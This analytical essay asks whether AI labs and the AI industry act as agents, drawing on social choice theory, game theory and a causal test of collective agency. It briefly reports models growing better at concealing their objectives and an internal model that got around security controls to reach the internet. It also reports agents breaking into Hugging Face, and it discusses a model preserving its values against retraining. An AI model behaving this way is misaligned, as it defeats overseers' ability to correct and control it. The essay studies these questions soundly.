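If a lab is a powerful agent whose goals may differ from humanity's, it resembles the AI systems that safety researchers worry about. A post from early 2024, *Analogies between scaling labs and misaligned superintelligent AI*, develops the comparison for labs such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which build ever larger models:

- Incentives: a lab must attract investors and users, so it may pursue something other than human welfare, as a badly trained AI might.
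- Power: labs seek money, computing power and political influence, which are useful for almost any goal.
- Openness: outsiders can see little of how a lab makes decisions, just as they struggle to see how a model works.
- Deception: labs assure the public that safety comes first, which is probably not always true.
- Resistance to correction: OpenAI's board fired Altman in November 2023 and had to take him back within days.
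- Escape from constraints: OpenAI quietly removed a ban on military contracts from its policies.

The post adds that labs consist of humans, that they differ from one another, and that it isn't a case for shutting them down. A Google DeepMind employee objected in the comments that most of the same points apply to individual AI safety researchers, who also have careers to advance and things they don't disclose. The reply was that labs have far more intelligence, money and power. A slight mismatch between what someone pursues and what is good for others does little harm if they are weak, but can do a great deal if they have enormous resources. That is a good reason to scrutinise labs more closely than individuals, but it doesn't show that a lab is a single agent, since a divided organisation can also do a lot of damage.

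The *Harvard Law Review* chapter offers a different explanation of the 2023 crisis, which is the most striking parallel. It starts from a theory by the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales about how companies lose their social commitments, which they call amoral drift. In this theory, a bidder offers to buy a company and make it more profitable by dropping its principles. Each shareholder might prefer that the company keep its principles, but knows their few shares won't decide the outcome, so they sell. Directors who see this coming drop the principles themselves to avoid a takeover.

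OpenAI had protected itself against shareholders, but not against "superstakeholders", the chapter's term for those who both held a stake in its profits and supplied something it couldn't do without. When the board fired Altman, staff threatened to resign in large numbers, and Microsoft, which supplied OpenAI's computing power, promised them all jobs. Some investors considered valuing OpenAI's shares at zero. Staff had a great deal to lose, since a sale of employees' shares that closed the following February valued the company at $80 billion, up from $29 billion a year earlier. The chapter presents this account as informed speculation, and many employees may also have acted out of loyalty to Altman or anger at the board. An independent review concluded that the board fired Altman because of a breakdown in trust, not a concern about safety.

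On this account, two groups with leverage overruled a third, and the company did not resist correction as an AI might resist being switched off. The staff's threat to leave for Microsoft fits especially badly with the idea of an organisation protecting itself, because carrying it out would have left OpenAI with hardly anyone to do its work. One can still say that the system of staff, investors and suppliers was hard to correct, but that claim is about incentives and doesn't require a single agent that wanted to survive.

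Anthropic's listing changes which kind of drift it should worry about. A hostile bidder can't buy control while the founders hold 50.1% of the votes, which largely rules out the kind of takeover that Hart and Zingales describe. Staff and suppliers could still threaten to withdraw what the company needs. Amazon and Google hold shares with almost no votes, but they could still have influence, since Microsoft's influence over OpenAI in 2023 didn't depend on votes.

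### Do companies optimise for anything?

Sceptics of the analogy between corporations and superintelligent AI object that corporations are not good enough at pursuing any definite outcome. A company may control vast resources, but people choose what to do with them, and most firms rely on one chief executive instead of a committee because committees choose badly. Even if a firm drifts towards an outcome nobody chose, such as ever more bureaucracy, a determined executive who wanted that outcome could probably bring it about faster. On this view, a lab could do many things but would be worse than its own chief executive at choosing the actions that lead to a given outcome.

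The best reply is that companies don't have to plan well, because they can try many things and keep what works. If a lab tests hundreds of small changes to its chatbot and keeps those that make people use it more, the chatbot may become steadily more flattering, though no one decided that it should. The lab may even find effective forms of flattery that no executive would have thought of. Such trial and error makes large companies very good at gaining customers and money, even if they would be clumsy at pursuing some other goal.

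The reply supports a narrower claim than the analogy needs. In the chatbot example, the lab does aim to increase use, since managers set that target, measure it and act on the results. Flattery is a by-product, and nothing in the lab represents it as an aim. Critics can still hold the lab to account for the flattery, but they would be wrong to look for a hidden plan. Success at raising one number also doesn't show that the whole lab pursues one coherent end. Another department may be working just as hard on a conflicting target, such as reducing users' dependence on the chatbot.

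### Where unity breaks down

On List's account, it is harder to count a lab as an agent when different groups can each make commitments for the company and no procedure settles conflicts between them. Disagreement alone doesn't stop a lab from being an agent.

Companies with a separate guardian for their mission run the "Ben & Jerry's risk", a term from a paper on OpenAI's governance described in Fortune (2026). When Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it accepted independent directors who chose their own successors and could override Unilever to protect the brand's social mission. Such guardians may harm investors and also achieve the opposite of what they intended. Anthropic's trust has less direct power, since it elects directors but does not overrule them. If the trust's directors and the founders' directors disagreed about a release, the full board could still settle the matter by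 vote, and the company would have one position even if nearly half the board disliked it.

Investors can also divide a lab when their interests lie partly outside it. A supplier that owns shares in the lab may profit both from the lab's success and from selling it computing power at a high price, so it has reasons to press for projects that use more chips. The lab can treat this pressure as part of its surroundings. But if the supplier could dictate which models the lab trains, observers would do better to treat the lab as part of the supplier.

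A newer problem is that a model's values may lead it to refuse its lab's requests. In the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026, Anthropic asked the model to refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately, even if Anthropic itself made the request. A human employee might also refuse on grounds of conscience, but the company could give the task to someone else. Copies of one model are likely to refuse the same request, so if the model writes most of a lab's code, its refusal would be more like a strike by almost the entire workforce.

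A company can restore unity by retraining a model in a way that it can't retrain its staff, but it may not always know whether the retraining worked. Anthropic warns in its filing that its models have become better at concealing their objectives, and that it may become less able to measure how well aligned they are. If the company removed Claude's objections whenever they became expensive, Claude's values would have no independent weight in the lab's decisions. But if Claude could preserve those values against the company's efforts to change them, the lab would contain a second agent that its board could not overrule.

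## Whether a competitive system can be described by a single goal

The AI development ecosystem could have an as-if goal even if it is not an agent. An as-if goal is a quantity that a system behaves as though it were maximising, whether or not anything in the system represents that quantity. People assume something like this when they say the industry is determined to move fast. Economists have studied the assumption for decades because many of their models treat a whole economy as one person. Some of their theorems show that a competitive system need not have an as-if goal, while others describe systems that do.

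### Arrow's theorem and systems that hold no vote

Suppose three labs want a common standard for releasing their most capable models. They rank the options like this:

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lab 1 | Open release | Paid access | No release |
| Lab 2 | Paid access | No release | Open release |
| Lab 3 | No release | Open release | Paid access |

Lab 3 would rather nobody released such models, but if they do come out, it doesn't want a rival to profit from them. Two labs prefer open release to paid access, two prefer paid access to no release, and two prefer no release to open release. Each lab's ranking is consistent, but the majority's preferences form a cycle. The Marquis de Condorcet described this paradox in 1785.

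Kenneth Arrow proved that other ways of combining rankings also run into trouble. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) gives the modern version, which asks for a rule that meets five conditions:

- Unrestricted domain: the rule works whatever rankings the individuals have.
- Social ordering: the result is always a ranking from better to worse, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
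- Weak Pareto: if everyone strictly prefers one option to another, so does the group.
- Non-dictatorship: there is no individual whose strict preferences always become the group's.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the group's ranking of two options depends only on how individuals rank those two.

No rule meets all five when there are three or more options. The List-Pettit theorem is a similar result for yes-or-no judgments.

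Arrow meant the theorem to cover markets as well as voting, so it is relevant to the AI industry, which doesn't vote on what to do. *A Difficulty in the Concept of Social Welfare* treats voting and the market as the two main ways capitalist democracies make social choices, since both turn many people's wishes into one outcome. It concludes that "the market mechanism does not create a rational social choice".

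Under the theorem, a competitive system can still follow a consistent ranking, but only if the rule that produces the ranking breaks one of the other conditions. For example, the ranking might always match one participant's wishes, or it might put one outcome above another that everybody prefers. The second possibility would look perverse in a voting rule, but competitors often end up with an outcome that they all dislike.

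The economist James Buchanan objected in 1954 that Arrow had no reason to expect a collective to be rational as an individual is. Arrow answered that without a consistent ranking, the final choice can depend on the order in which options are compared. If the three labs first compare open release with paid access, open release wins and then loses to no release. If they start with paid access and no release, paid access wins and then loses to open release. A committee therefore has good reason to want a consistent ranking. An industry has no similar need, and its standards may well depend on which product happened to come out first. So Buchanan's objection seems right about industries, and it counts against assuming that they have a single goal.

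Maximising output can be the industry's single goal only if there is a way to compare different mixes of goods. Arrow considered ranking outcomes by total output in a world with only one good, where this is easy. With several goods, someone has to decide how much of one is worth a given amount of another. Market prices could settle this, but they usually depend on how income is distributed. Whether a year with more chips and fewer new models counts as more AI output would then depend partly on which buyers had money to spend.

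### Agreeing for opposite reasons

Arrow's framework leaves out uncertainty. A rational agent that is unsure what will happen needs beliefs as well as preferences. In the standard theory, it gives each possible outcome a probability and a value, then picks the option with the highest expected value.

Suppose two labs, North and South, have agreed to limit the size of their training runs. If they drop the limit, one of them will dominate the market. Each lab values dominating at 1, being dominated at −2 and keeping the limit at 0, and each is 90% sure it would win.

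| | Chance that North wins | Value if North wins | Value if South wins | Expected value of dropping the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 90% | 1 | −2 | 0.7 |
| South | 10% | −2 | 1 | 0.7 |
| Average of the two | 50% | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

Both labs want to drop the limit, but only because they disagree about who would win. An agent with their average beliefs and values would keep it. Giving this agent a different probability wouldn't change its choice, because it values both outcomes at −0.5.

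Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979), in *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making*, proved that this problem is general. They required a procedure to derive the group's beliefs only from members' beliefs and its values only from members' values. It also had to adopt any belief that all members share, and never choose an option when every member would prefer another. The only procedures that meet these conditions take the group's beliefs from a single member, the dictator. The economist Philippe Mongin later reached similar conclusions about dictatorship from the axioms that supporters of expected-value reasoning regard most highly. In the example, the combined agent would side with the labs if North had more than about 82% of the weight in both beliefs and values, but other proposals could recreate the conflict as long as South had any weight.

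*When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?* (2025) finds the same conflict for a wider class of preferences than the standard theory allows. A group could also suspend judgment by holding a range of probabilities. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) finds that if such a group must follow unanimous preferences and never hold a preference that no member shares, it can respect every member's preferences only if all members hold the same precise probabilities.

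The obvious reply is that a group need not respect unanimity of this kind. Dietrich (2021), in *Fully Bayesian Aggregation*, gives the example of citizens who all want their state to leave a union. Some think that leaving will open the country to the world, others think that it will isolate the country, and each side wants the outcome it expects. Following Mongin, Dietrich calls such agreement spurious. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004) showed that a group can use weighted averages of its members' beliefs and values if it only has to respect unanimity where members share the relevant beliefs.

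Averaging beliefs causes a different problem when the members learn something new. The group's decision can depend on whether it averages beliefs before or after revising them, and a rational agent's decision shouldn't depend on that order. Dietrich adapts a story about two gentlemen who are each confident of winning a duel. Treated as one agent with averaged beliefs and values, the pair opposes fighting. Both men then learn that the second does not have a better weapon. If the pair revises its averaged beliefs by the usual rule of probability, it comes to favour the duel, with an expected value of about 0.08. If each man revises his own beliefs before the pair averages them, it still opposes the duel, with an expected value of −0.19.

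Dietrich proves that, under mild conditions, only one kind of rule avoids this. Under such a rule, the group still averages its members' values. To form its beliefs, it raises each member's probability for a possibility to the power of that member's weight, multiplies the results, and rescales them so that the group's probabilities add up to 1.

A group whose members disagree about the facts can therefore be fully rational only if it sometimes overrules them when they agree for opposite reasons. A lab's board could overrule two of its departments in this way, but nobody can overrule North and South, so they will drop the limit. An observer who modelled them as one agent with averaged beliefs and values would wrongly predict that they would keep it.

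### Why a market need not behave like one rational buyer

Another approach is to look at what the participants buy rather than what they think. The consumer in economics textbooks has stable tastes, owns some goods, and trades them for the best bundle they can afford. Their excess demand for each good is the amount they want at the going prices minus the amount they already have. The market's excess demand is the sum of this over all consumers.

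In the 1970s, Hugo Sonnenschein, Rolf Mantel and Gérard Debreu worked out how much of the individual's rationality survives this addition. Kirman (1992), in *Whom or What Does the Representative Individual Represent?*, explains that only three properties do:

- Continuity: a small change in prices does not make demand jump.
- Walras's law: the total value of excess demand is zero at any prices, because everyone stays within their budget.
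- Only relative prices matter: doubling every price changes nothing.

Debreu showed that any pattern of demand with these properties could come from some group of textbook consumers, as long as no price is too close to zero. The properties do not include consistency of choice, so the market as a whole may choose one bundle when another is available and later choose the second when the first is available, which no textbook consumer would do. The result holds even if consumers have identical tastes and almost equal incomes. Kirman concludes that "individual maximization does not engender collective rationality".

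Sometimes consumers' total purchases are consistent enough that one imaginary "representative" consumer would buy exactly what they buy between them. Even then, the representative may be a poor guide to what anyone wants. Kirman describes an example by Michael Jerison in which two consumers both prefer what they get in situation A to what they get in situation B, but the representative prefers B. This is possible because the representative only has to match the total purchases, which don't show who gets what. Similarly, even if a single set of preferences explained everything the AI industry buys, the industry could "prefer" a situation that every lab in it thinks is worse.

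The representative may also change when policy changes. Kirman cites a model of the stock market in which a new limit on borrowing affects only some investors. An analyst can construct a representative investor for the market before the limit and another for the market after it, but the two differ, so the first gives misleading predictions about the limit's effects. Export controls on chips affect some labs much more than others, so a goal inferred from the industry's past behaviour could likewise give misleading predictions about the controls' effects.

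In *The Non-Existence of Representative Agents*, Jackson and Yariv (2018) find that a group's combined preferences very rarely have the same form as its members' preferences. Suppose two investors have an equal say in a lab and differ only in how cautious they are. On a standard scale, where 0 means indifference to risk, one is at 0.2 and the other at 0.8. Their combined caution falls from 0.5 when the payoff they share is 1 to about 0.24 when it is 100, even though neither investor's own caution changes.

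These results show only what can happen in a market. Kirman also reports that differences between people can make a market more orderly. In an example by Jean-Michel Grandmont, consumers' tastes are so spread out that total demand is well behaved even if they don't choose rationally, as long as they keep to their budgets. So regular behaviour by a market is weak evidence about how the people in it think.

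A group of firms is easier to describe by a single goal than a group of consumers. If firms take prices as given, maximise profit and don't affect one another's production, they jointly produce what a single owner of them all would choose at those prices. But there are few leading AI labs, so their decisions can affect prices, and how fast one lab moves affects what its rivals earn. Game theory describes competitors like these better than a single-owner model does.

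### Games in which rivals act as if they shared a goal

Suppose two labs each choose whether to be careful or to race. Each cell of the table gives Lab A's payoff and then Lab B's.

| | B is careful | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A is careful | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A races | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

Whatever its rival does, a lab gains 1 by racing, since it gets 4 instead of 3 if the rival is careful and 2 instead of 1 if the rival races. Both therefore race and get 2 each, although each would get 3 if both were careful.

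We can give each combination of choices a score equal to the number of labs that race (0, 1 or 2). When one lab changes its choice, the score changes by exactly as much as that lab's payoff. Economists call such a score a potential, and a game that has one is a potential game. Dov Monderer and Lloyd Shapley set out the theory in 1996. If the labs take turns making changes that raise their own payoffs, each change also raises the potential, until it can rise no further. The pair therefore acts as if it were maximising the number of labs that race.

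The potential ranks the outcomes consistently, but it ranks mutual racing above mutual care, even though both labs prefer mutual care. Arrow's theorem does not rule out this kind of ranking, because the theorem covers only rankings that respect unanimous preferences. Jerison's representative consumer can likewise prefer an outcome that every actual consumer likes less, but the case of the two labs is simple enough to check by hand.

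The reason is that the potential leaves out part of the payoffs. A lab in this game gets 3, plus 1 if it races, minus 2 if its rival races. Its own choice can't prevent the loss of 2, so the loss doesn't affect what it chooses. Candogan, Menache and colleagues (2010), in *Flows and Decompositions of Games*, call this the nonstrategic part of a game. It affects how good the outcomes are for the players, but not which outcomes are stable. If a rival's racing reduced a lab's payoff by 20 instead of 2, both labs would still race. They would also race if it raised the payoff by 2, perhaps because the rival published useful research, and that would be the best outcome for both. An outsider who saw only that the labs were racing couldn't tell these cases apart.

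The labs don't share a purpose, since each gains if the other holds back. Neither needs to know that the potential exists, and nothing in the game represents it. The potential can be used to predict what the labs will do, but so can the rule we derived it from, that each lab picks whichever option benefits it more.

### Whether the industry defends its as-if goal

Suppose a government imposes a fine worth 2 on any lab that races. A lab that races against a careful rival now gets 2 instead of 4, and two racing labs get 0 each. Racing therefore leaves a lab 1 worse off than being careful, whatever its rival does. The potential is now 0 with no racers, −1 with one and −2 with two, so the labs act as if they were maximising care. Any fine above 1 has this effect, and a fine of exactly 1 leaves the labs indifferent between racing and being careful.

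The as-if goal reverses without resistance because the potential has no lasting aim behind it. An agent that wanted racing for its own sake might also slow down if fined, but we would expect it to keep looking for ways to race, such as moving abroad, hiding its work or campaigning against the fine.

Industry lobbying could look like a defence of this kind, but in the example both labs would lobby for the fine, because it raises each lab's payoff from 2 to 3. If B's racing did A no harm, each lab would still gain 1 by racing, so both would still race and the potential would be the same as before. But A would now oppose the fine, because its payoff would fall from 4 to 3. B would still support it, because its payoff would rise from 2 to 3.

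The same as-if goal is therefore compatible with labs lobbying for the fine, against it, or on both sides. To predict which, we have to know each lab's payoffs, including the part that the potential leaves out. A lab that lobbies against a rule is usually an agent defending its own interests. A trade association with a budget and a way of making decisions might be a group agent, but it would act for its members and not for the whole ecosystem, which includes the governments it lobbies.

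Lobbying would be better evidence that the ecosystem has a goal if labs spent money to defeat a rule that would benefit them. Even then, they might have misjudged their interests. The absence of lobbying for regulation is also hard to interpret. If getting the fine introduced cost 1.5, neither lab would pay that alone to gain 1, although together they would gain 2.

### A game with no as-if goal

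Some competitive systems have no potential at all. Suppose a leading lab and an imitator must each choose to work on either chatbots or coding tools. The imitator gets 1 if they choose the same product and −1 if they don't, and the leader's payoffs are the reverse. This game has the same structure as matching pennies.

Both labs start on chatbots. The leader switches to coding tools and gains 2, the imitator follows and gains 2, the leader goes back to chatbots and gains 2, and the imitator follows again and gains 2. The labs are back where they started, but their gains add up to 8. A potential would have to rise by 8 and also return to its original value, which is impossible. In the racing game, by contrast, the gains and losses around any such circuit cancel out. For example, if each lab starts racing and then each stops, the changes are 1, 1, −1 and −1.

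No pair of fixed choices is stable in the imitation game, because one of the labs always wants to switch. Any move towards coding tools soon reverses, so someone who watched only briefly might mistake it for the industry's direction. Each lab has a clear goal, but the two labs don't jointly push any quantity upwards.

Candogan and colleagues prove that every game with finitely many players and choices splits into a potential part, a nonstrategic part and a "harmonic" part, which contains conflicts like the one between leader and imitator. The AI industry probably has some of each. For example, several labs may all gain from buying more computing power while they also chase and avoid one another's products. The extent to which the industry has a single as-if goal therefore depends on how close its payoffs are to those of a potential game. If the two sets of payoffs never differ by more than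 0.1, no lab can gain more than 0.2 by leaving an outcome that is stable in the potential game.

### Whether AI development is really a race

All these examples assume that a lab benefits from racing. In *AI as a Trojan horse race*, the AI researcher Katja Grace (2026) argues that this isn't clear. Many groups are certainly trying to build AI as fast as they can, but that doesn't show that hurrying is in their interest. Similarly, people can play chess aggressively in a room where all the prizes are for checkers, and their playing doesn't make it a chess tournament.

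Grace compares the labs to enemy cities, each racing to be the first to drag a wooden horse through its own gates. The horses may contain treasure or enemy soldiers. Knowing that its enemies are bringing in horses isn't enough reason for a city to hurry, because if the horses contain soldiers, the first city to bring one in only harms itself.

To add this risk to the two-lab game, suppose a lab that races still gains 1 if its AI stays under control, but loses 3 if control fails. With a 10% chance of failure, the lab gains 0.6 on average by racing. At 25% it gains nothing, and at 50% it loses 1, as it did under the fine. A lab that believed the risk was this high would slow down without any government forcing it to.

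How labs act depends on the risk they think they face, even if they are wrong. Grace's distinction matters more for how people justify racing. Some say that a lab must move fast even if this harms others, or that asking rivals to slow down is pointless because their incentives commit them to racing. Both arguments require that racing is really in a lab's interest, and the fact that everyone is racing doesn't show that it is.

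Grace's comparison fits best if each lab bears the risk from its own AI. If one lab's failure would harm everyone, a lab whose rival is already racing may reduce the danger very little by holding back. Suppose a lab that races alone gets a payoff of only 2, because it creates a danger that wouldn't otherwise exist, and the other payoffs keep their original values. A lab now does better by being careful if its rival is careful, but by racing if its rival races.

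| Payoffs | Potential with no racers | With one racer | With two racers | Where the labs end up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original game | 0 | 1 | 2 | Both race |
| Fine of 2 | 0 | −1 | −2 | Both are careful |
| Racing alone pays only 2 | 0 | −1 | 0 | Both race or both are careful, depending on where they start |

With the payoffs in the last row, two labs that are already racing will continue, since neither gains by stopping alone. But if they could agree to stop together, neither would have a reason to break the agreement, whereas in the original game each would break it at once. Two racing labs look the same in either game, so to tell which one they are in, an observer would have to see what one lab does when it is confident that the other has slowed down.

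## Whether treating the group as an agent predicts what it does

To find out what racing labs would do if a rival slowed down or a new law came into force, someone has to change the circumstances, or find a case where they changed, and compare the result with what each theory predicts. Watching the race isn't enough. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) bases a formal test of group agency on this idea. A group counts as an agent if a simpler model, with one rational actor in place of the group, correctly predicts the effects of interventions. Like Dennett's intentional stance, the test uses only behaviour, but it specifies which predictions have to succeed.

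### How the test works

The test starts from a causal game, which is a diagram showing who makes each decision, the chance events and the payoffs, with arrows from causes to effects. Jørgensen and colleagues add a rule for each item in the diagram. For a decision, the rule is the decision-maker's policy, such as "release a model if it passes its danger tests". One rule can depend on another. For example, a lab may adopt a stricter policy if a regulator doubles the fine for unsafe releases.

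An intervention sets one or more of these rules from outside and lets the others adjust. A decision-maker is an agent with a certain goal if its policy is the best one for that goal whatever the other rules are. Even a lab that maximised profit under every tax would not count as a profit-maximising agent if it stopped doing so when a rival went bankrupt.

The standard is far too easy to meet, though, if we can choose any goal we like. Suppose someone claims that every outcome is worth 5 to a lab. All policies then do equally well, so whatever the lab does is the best it can do. The claim can never be wrong because it rules nothing out, and the same claim about a rock would make the rock an agent too.

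Jørgensen and colleagues therefore define a non-trivial agent as one that would act differently on the same inputs in at least two of the situations that interventions can create. This excludes the rock but still allows empty goals. An office whose policies changed erratically from one situation to the next would count as a non-trivial agent that values every outcome at 5. We learn something from calling a group an agent only if we also give it a goal that rules out some behaviour.

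A detailed model of a lab might include every employee, while a simple one includes only the lab. To connect them, the modeller specifies which employees' decisions make up the lab's decision, and how an intervention that affects employees, such as a bonus for fast releases, translates into a change in the lab's goal or situation. The simple model is an abstraction of the detailed one if both give the same results when nobody intervenes and under every intervention the modeller has translated.

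### A system that pursues what neither part pursues

The main example is an actor-critic, a type of AI system that learns from rewards. The actor chooses an action, which affects the state of the world, which in turn affects the chance of a reward. The critic predicts how much reward each action will bring. The critic's only goal is to predict accurately, and the actor's only goal is a high score from the critic, so neither aims for the reward itself.

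Suppose the actor in a chatbot chooses between brief and detailed answers. Brief answers satisfy 30% of users and detailed answers satisfy 60%. The system gets a reward from 80% of satisfied users and 20% of dissatisfied ones. An accurate critic scores brief answers 0.38 and detailed answers 0.56, so the actor gives detailed answers. If researchers swap the reward rates, so that the system gets a reward from 20% of satisfied users and 80% of dissatisfied ones, the critic's scores become 0.62 for brief answers and 0.44 for detailed ones, and the actor switches to brief answers.

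A single agent that wanted the reward would have made the same choice both times. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that this holds for every combination of probabilities in their version of the system, so the single-agent model is a valid abstraction. The model also reveals an incentive that someone checking each part separately could miss. The system as a whole clearly has an incentive to influence the state, which here is whether users are satisfied, but a standard method for inferring incentives from a diagram suggests that neither the actor nor the critic has one.

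The same thing could happen in a lab. Engineers might try only to score well on internal evaluations, while evaluators try only to predict what customers will pay for. The lab would then pursue revenue even though neither team did. But the single-agent model of the actor-critic doesn't include a critic, so it can't predict what happens when someone tampers with it. Likewise, a model of the lab as a revenue-seeking agent could predict its response to a change in demand but fail if new evaluators scored models on safety. Whether a group passes the test therefore depends on which interventions the test covers.

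A shared goal isn't enough to pass. In another of their examples, two decision-makers always receive the same payoff. Suppose they are two labs choosing a safety standard. Each gets 1 if both choose the weak standard, 2 if both choose the strong one, and 0 if they choose differently. If both are using the weak standard, neither gains by switching alone, so they can get stuck there. A single agent controlling both labs would always choose the strong standard, so the single-agent model predicts the wrong choice when the labs are stuck. It predicts correctly if each lab assumes that the other will adapt to its choice, because both then choose the strong standard. So whether two labs with identical goals form a collective agent depends on how each expects the other to respond.

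### When the parts can't add up to an agent

Jørgensen and colleagues also prove a result, their Proposition 16, that rules out collective agency in some cases. It applies to a simple model that is an abstraction of a detailed one, provided that every change the simple model can represent corresponds to some change in the detailed model. The group is not a non-trivial agent in the simple model if two further conditions hold:

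- Each part of the group keeps the same policy whatever else in the system changes.
- The simple model preserves every difference in the information that the group's decision depends on.

If no part ever changes its policy, the parts together always respond to the same information in the same way, and a faithful summary of their behaviour can't show a change in policy. The summary has to be faithful because leaving out information can make a fixed policy look flexible. For example, suppose an automatic door opens for staff but never for visitors. If a model records only that somebody arrived, the door will seem to open more readily whenever more of the arrivals are staff.

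A part with a fixed policy can still react to what happens, as a vending machine responds to coins by the same rule every day. This makes the test stricter than List's conditions for agency in one respect. List and Pettit's robot, which sets fallen cylinders upright, is an agent on their account, but not a non-trivial one if its program would stay the same whatever its movements achieved. The same would be true of a release committee whose members always voted honestly by fixed criteria, under a fixed voting rule, if the model recorded all the evidence they saw. The committee could still reach judgments that most of its members reject.

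The proposition has no consequences for groups whose parts adapt, and labs do change their policies when laws, customers or rivals change. It therefore doesn't show whether labs or the AI development ecosystem are agents.

### A simulation of countries as agents

To show how the test could work, Jørgensen and colleagues simulated five countries with a total of 1,000 citizens. Each country votes on how much to pollute. Citizens benefit from their own country's pollution up to a point, but are harmed by the total from all five. The researchers then made pollution less attractive to some citizens, as a tax or a campaign might, and recalculated the votes.

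The simpler model replaces each country's citizens with one agent that has the same kind of goal as a citizen. The researchers trained a neural network on 1,000 sets of interventions to map changes in the citizens to changes in the countries' goals, then tested it on 500 new sets. They compared its errors with those of a baseline that always predicts that the intervention won't change pollution levels.

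| Voting rule | How it works | Error of agent model | Error of baseline | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vickrey-Clarke-Groves | Citizens report their preferences, payments make honesty worthwhile, and the country chooses the level with the greatest total benefit | 0.062 | 1.254 | 95.0% lower |
| Median voting | The country adopts the median vote | 0.142 | 1.248 | 88.6% lower |
| Random dictator | A citizen drawn at random decides | 5.077 | 4.645 | 9.3% higher |

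The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves result is the least surprising because the sum of the citizens' goals has the same form as a single agent's goal, so each country is exactly an agent by design. The small remaining error comes from the neural network. The median voting result is more informative because nothing guaranteed that treating the country as an agent would work. Under a random dictator, a perfectly rational person makes each decision, but nobody can predict which person, so the country has no stable goal to learn.

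The percentages overstate the evidence for agency. The baseline ignores the interventions, so a model that took them into account without treating countries as agents might also have beaten it. The agent model is also very flexible, because some set of goals for the five countries would produce any given five pollution levels exactly, and the network can output different goals for each set of interventions. A good fit may therefore show only that pollution depends on the interventions in a regular way. A stricter test would let a country's goal depend only on changes to its own citizens, then use that goal to predict how the country reacts to changes abroad.

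The simulation also can't show that real countries or companies behave like the simulated ones. Its designers decided what the citizens wanted, assumed that the votes settle into a stable outcome, and included no parties or lobbyists. They present it as a proof of concept and say they put simplicity before realism. The method doesn't describe how agents learn along the way, so it would miss cycles like the one in which an imitator keeps following a leading lab from product to product.

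### What each theory predicts about labs

Nobody has built a detailed causal game of an AI lab, but the theories still predict different outcomes when something changes.

| Change | If the lab is an agent | If competition steers the labs | If executives' wishes explain everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rival releases a stronger model with weak safeguards | Each lab responds according to its own established priorities, so labs may differ | The leading labs all speed up or relax their rules | The response depends on what current executives believe |
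| The lab replaces its chief executive | It keeps making the same trade-offs | It keeps pace with its rivals | Its priorities change |
| A law makes fast development more expensive | It looks for other ways to reach its goal | All labs slow down, and speed up again if the cost disappears | It depends on the executives' views and personal liability |

A change of chief executive would be the best way to tell whether a lab has goals apart from its leader's. Altman's removal from OpenAI in 2023 was too brief to show anything about the company's goals without him. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has had a lasting change of chief executive since. There is more evidence, much of it in writing, about how labs respond to rivals.

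### Promises that depend on rivals

Labs publish voluntary safety frameworks that set out the dangers they will test for and the safeguards they will require. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) assessed the frameworks of twelve companies against 65 criteria, partly because new laws increasingly rely on these frameworks to hold companies to account.

In its first framework, from September 2023, Anthropic promised to pause development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. It dropped this promise in February 2026. Semafor reported that one executive said this was because unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". In a statement quoted by Firstpost, the company cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

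The version of July 2026, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), contains three commitments that depend on what competitors do:

- If Anthropic has or is about to have a highly capable model, and clear evidence that no competitor soon will, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It can stop delaying if it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
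- If there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, Anthropic will at least match their safety and delay until it does.
- If a competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay.

These commitments are useful for testing theories because they pair situations with responses, much as a policy in a causal game does. They don't cover a situation where a careless rival is close behind. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in cases they don't cover, but it doesn't promise to pause.

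OpenAI had already updated its Preparedness Framework in April 2025 to let it relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without similar protections, as Digital Watch's *OpenAI updates safety rules amid AI race* describes. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and check that it didn't meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm. It also said it would keep its safeguards stronger than its rival's.

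Two labs with very different boards and owners therefore made important safety promises conditional on what their rivals do, within about ten months of each other, as we would expect if competition steers the labs. But Anthropic wrote in its policy that the situation it feared, in which careful developers pause while careless ones set the pace, "has not yet arisen". Competition that works like natural selection changes an industry by driving out firms that have already lost customers. Anthropic changed its rule before that happened, so somebody must have acted on a forecast of lost customers. That somebody could have been the lab as an agent or simply its executives.

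### What labs did in 2026

In September 2026, 华尔街见闻's *“裁判”不想给阿莫迪吹暂停* predicted that no lab would slow down first, even though all of them would sincerely like the whole industry to slow down. If one lab delayed a release by three months for safety checks and a rival launched a new model a week later, it argued, customers would quickly move to the rival. Days earlier, the four biggest labs had all endorsed a slower pace within nine hours, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. A lab gives up little by endorsing a slowdown, so the endorsements alone were hardly evidence against the prediction.

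Some labs have since slowed down. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports that Anthropic put off the first stage of training its next model until at least January 2027. OpenAI had delayed training its most powerful models in September, after an internal model got around security controls to reach the internet. It had also paused training earlier in the summer. Altman said the company was forced to pause because its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026).

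These delays count against the strong claim that no lab will slow down unless its rivals do. They are less of a problem for the weaker claim that competition limits how much a lab will slow down alone. Anthropic's delay was for at least six weeks, and *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's shares rose by about 7% after the announcement. That could mean investors didn't expect the delay to cost much, but one day's trading is weak evidence, especially as there were rumours that weekend of an Anthropic breakthrough in defeating encryption.

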